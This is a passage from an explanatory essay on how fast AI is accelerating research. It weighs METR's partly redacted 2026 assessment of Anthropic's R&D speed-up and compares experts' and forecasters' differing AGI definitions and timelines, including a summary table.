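There are other reasons for caution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. According to Cotra, the removed material includes the reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) says it also includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders can't check either. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times,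 and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says this lower figure may mean that Anthropic's earlier progress was better than its scores showed, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

Anthropic's own statements had been more cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version said it was plausible that the company had passed that mark, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling due to AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low but said Anthropic had plausibly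 already crossed the threshold.

A real speed-up seems likely, because METR saw important evidence that Anthropic hasn't published and took no payment from the company. But the size of the speed-up is much less certain, and METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes. The speed-up is also on tasks with clear answers, and a missing ingredient might need a different kind of research. Suppose continual learning would take ten years at the old pace. If AI doubled the speed of everything, it would take five. But if AI made half the work ten times as fast and couldn't speed up the other half, such as long trials in real jobs, it would take $5 + 0.5 = 5.5$ years, and speeding up the first half further could never bring the total below five.

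### What the forecasters are forecasting

The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to tell a year from now whether the prediction came true. Other forecasters do define AGI, but their definitions differ.

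In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself so quickly that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at up to 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at over 50. They disagree about whether better AI could keep getting much more out of a fixed supply of computing power and data. Erdil sees too little evidence that this would continue for long. Kokotajlo thinks that once AI does all the research, limitations such as the need for huge amounts of data "will melt away relatively quickly". So Kokotajlo, like Patel, accepts that today's models lack something important and still expects superintelligence soon.

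Kokotajlo's group forecasts two milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The first, a superhuman AI researcher, is reached roughly when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. The second is AI that outdoes top experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 but puts the chance a little below half.

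Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, sets a lower bar with "minimal AGI", an AI that can do the kinds of thinking that people typically can. Digg reported in November that he gave it a 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028 (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). The Forecasting Research Institute set a much higher bar for its panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and others. According to Lee, the institute's definition requires AI to beat a professional in the top tenth at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for no more than five times a person's cost. The panel's dates, from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), assume that AI meets this bar by the end of the century.

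| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any expert, after an intelligence explosion | Over 50% before 2029 |
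| Erdil | AI better than any expert, after an intelligence explosion | 10–20% before 2029 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Institute's superforecasters | AI better than top-tenth professionals at nearly all non-physical work | Median 2047 |
| Institute's experts | AI better than top-tenth professionals at nearly all non-physical work | Median 2050 |

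Legg and the panel could both be right, since an AI as capable as a typical person might come decades before one that beats top professionals at nearly everything. Kokotajlo's group does disagree with the panel, perhaps partly because the panel answered in April and May, before most of the year's results in mathematics and six months before METR's assessment.

AI progress has been faster than most forecasters expected but slower than the most optimistic predicted. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months took six to eighteen. Kokotajlo's group was also too optimistic. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading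 AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the group's best-known scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75.

Their forecasts have also changed a lot. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and by November the whole group expected one in 2027. Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment as the biggest single reason. Even under their most aggressive model, a speed-up as large as the one they infer from that assessment had less than a 4 per cent chance. This is a reason to distrust the model, but also to wonder whether the inferred speed-up is too high. Most of the evidence that could settle this is secret.

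Erdil has made two predictions for 2027 that outsiders will be able to check. He expects that AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and that it will control robots well enough to do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.
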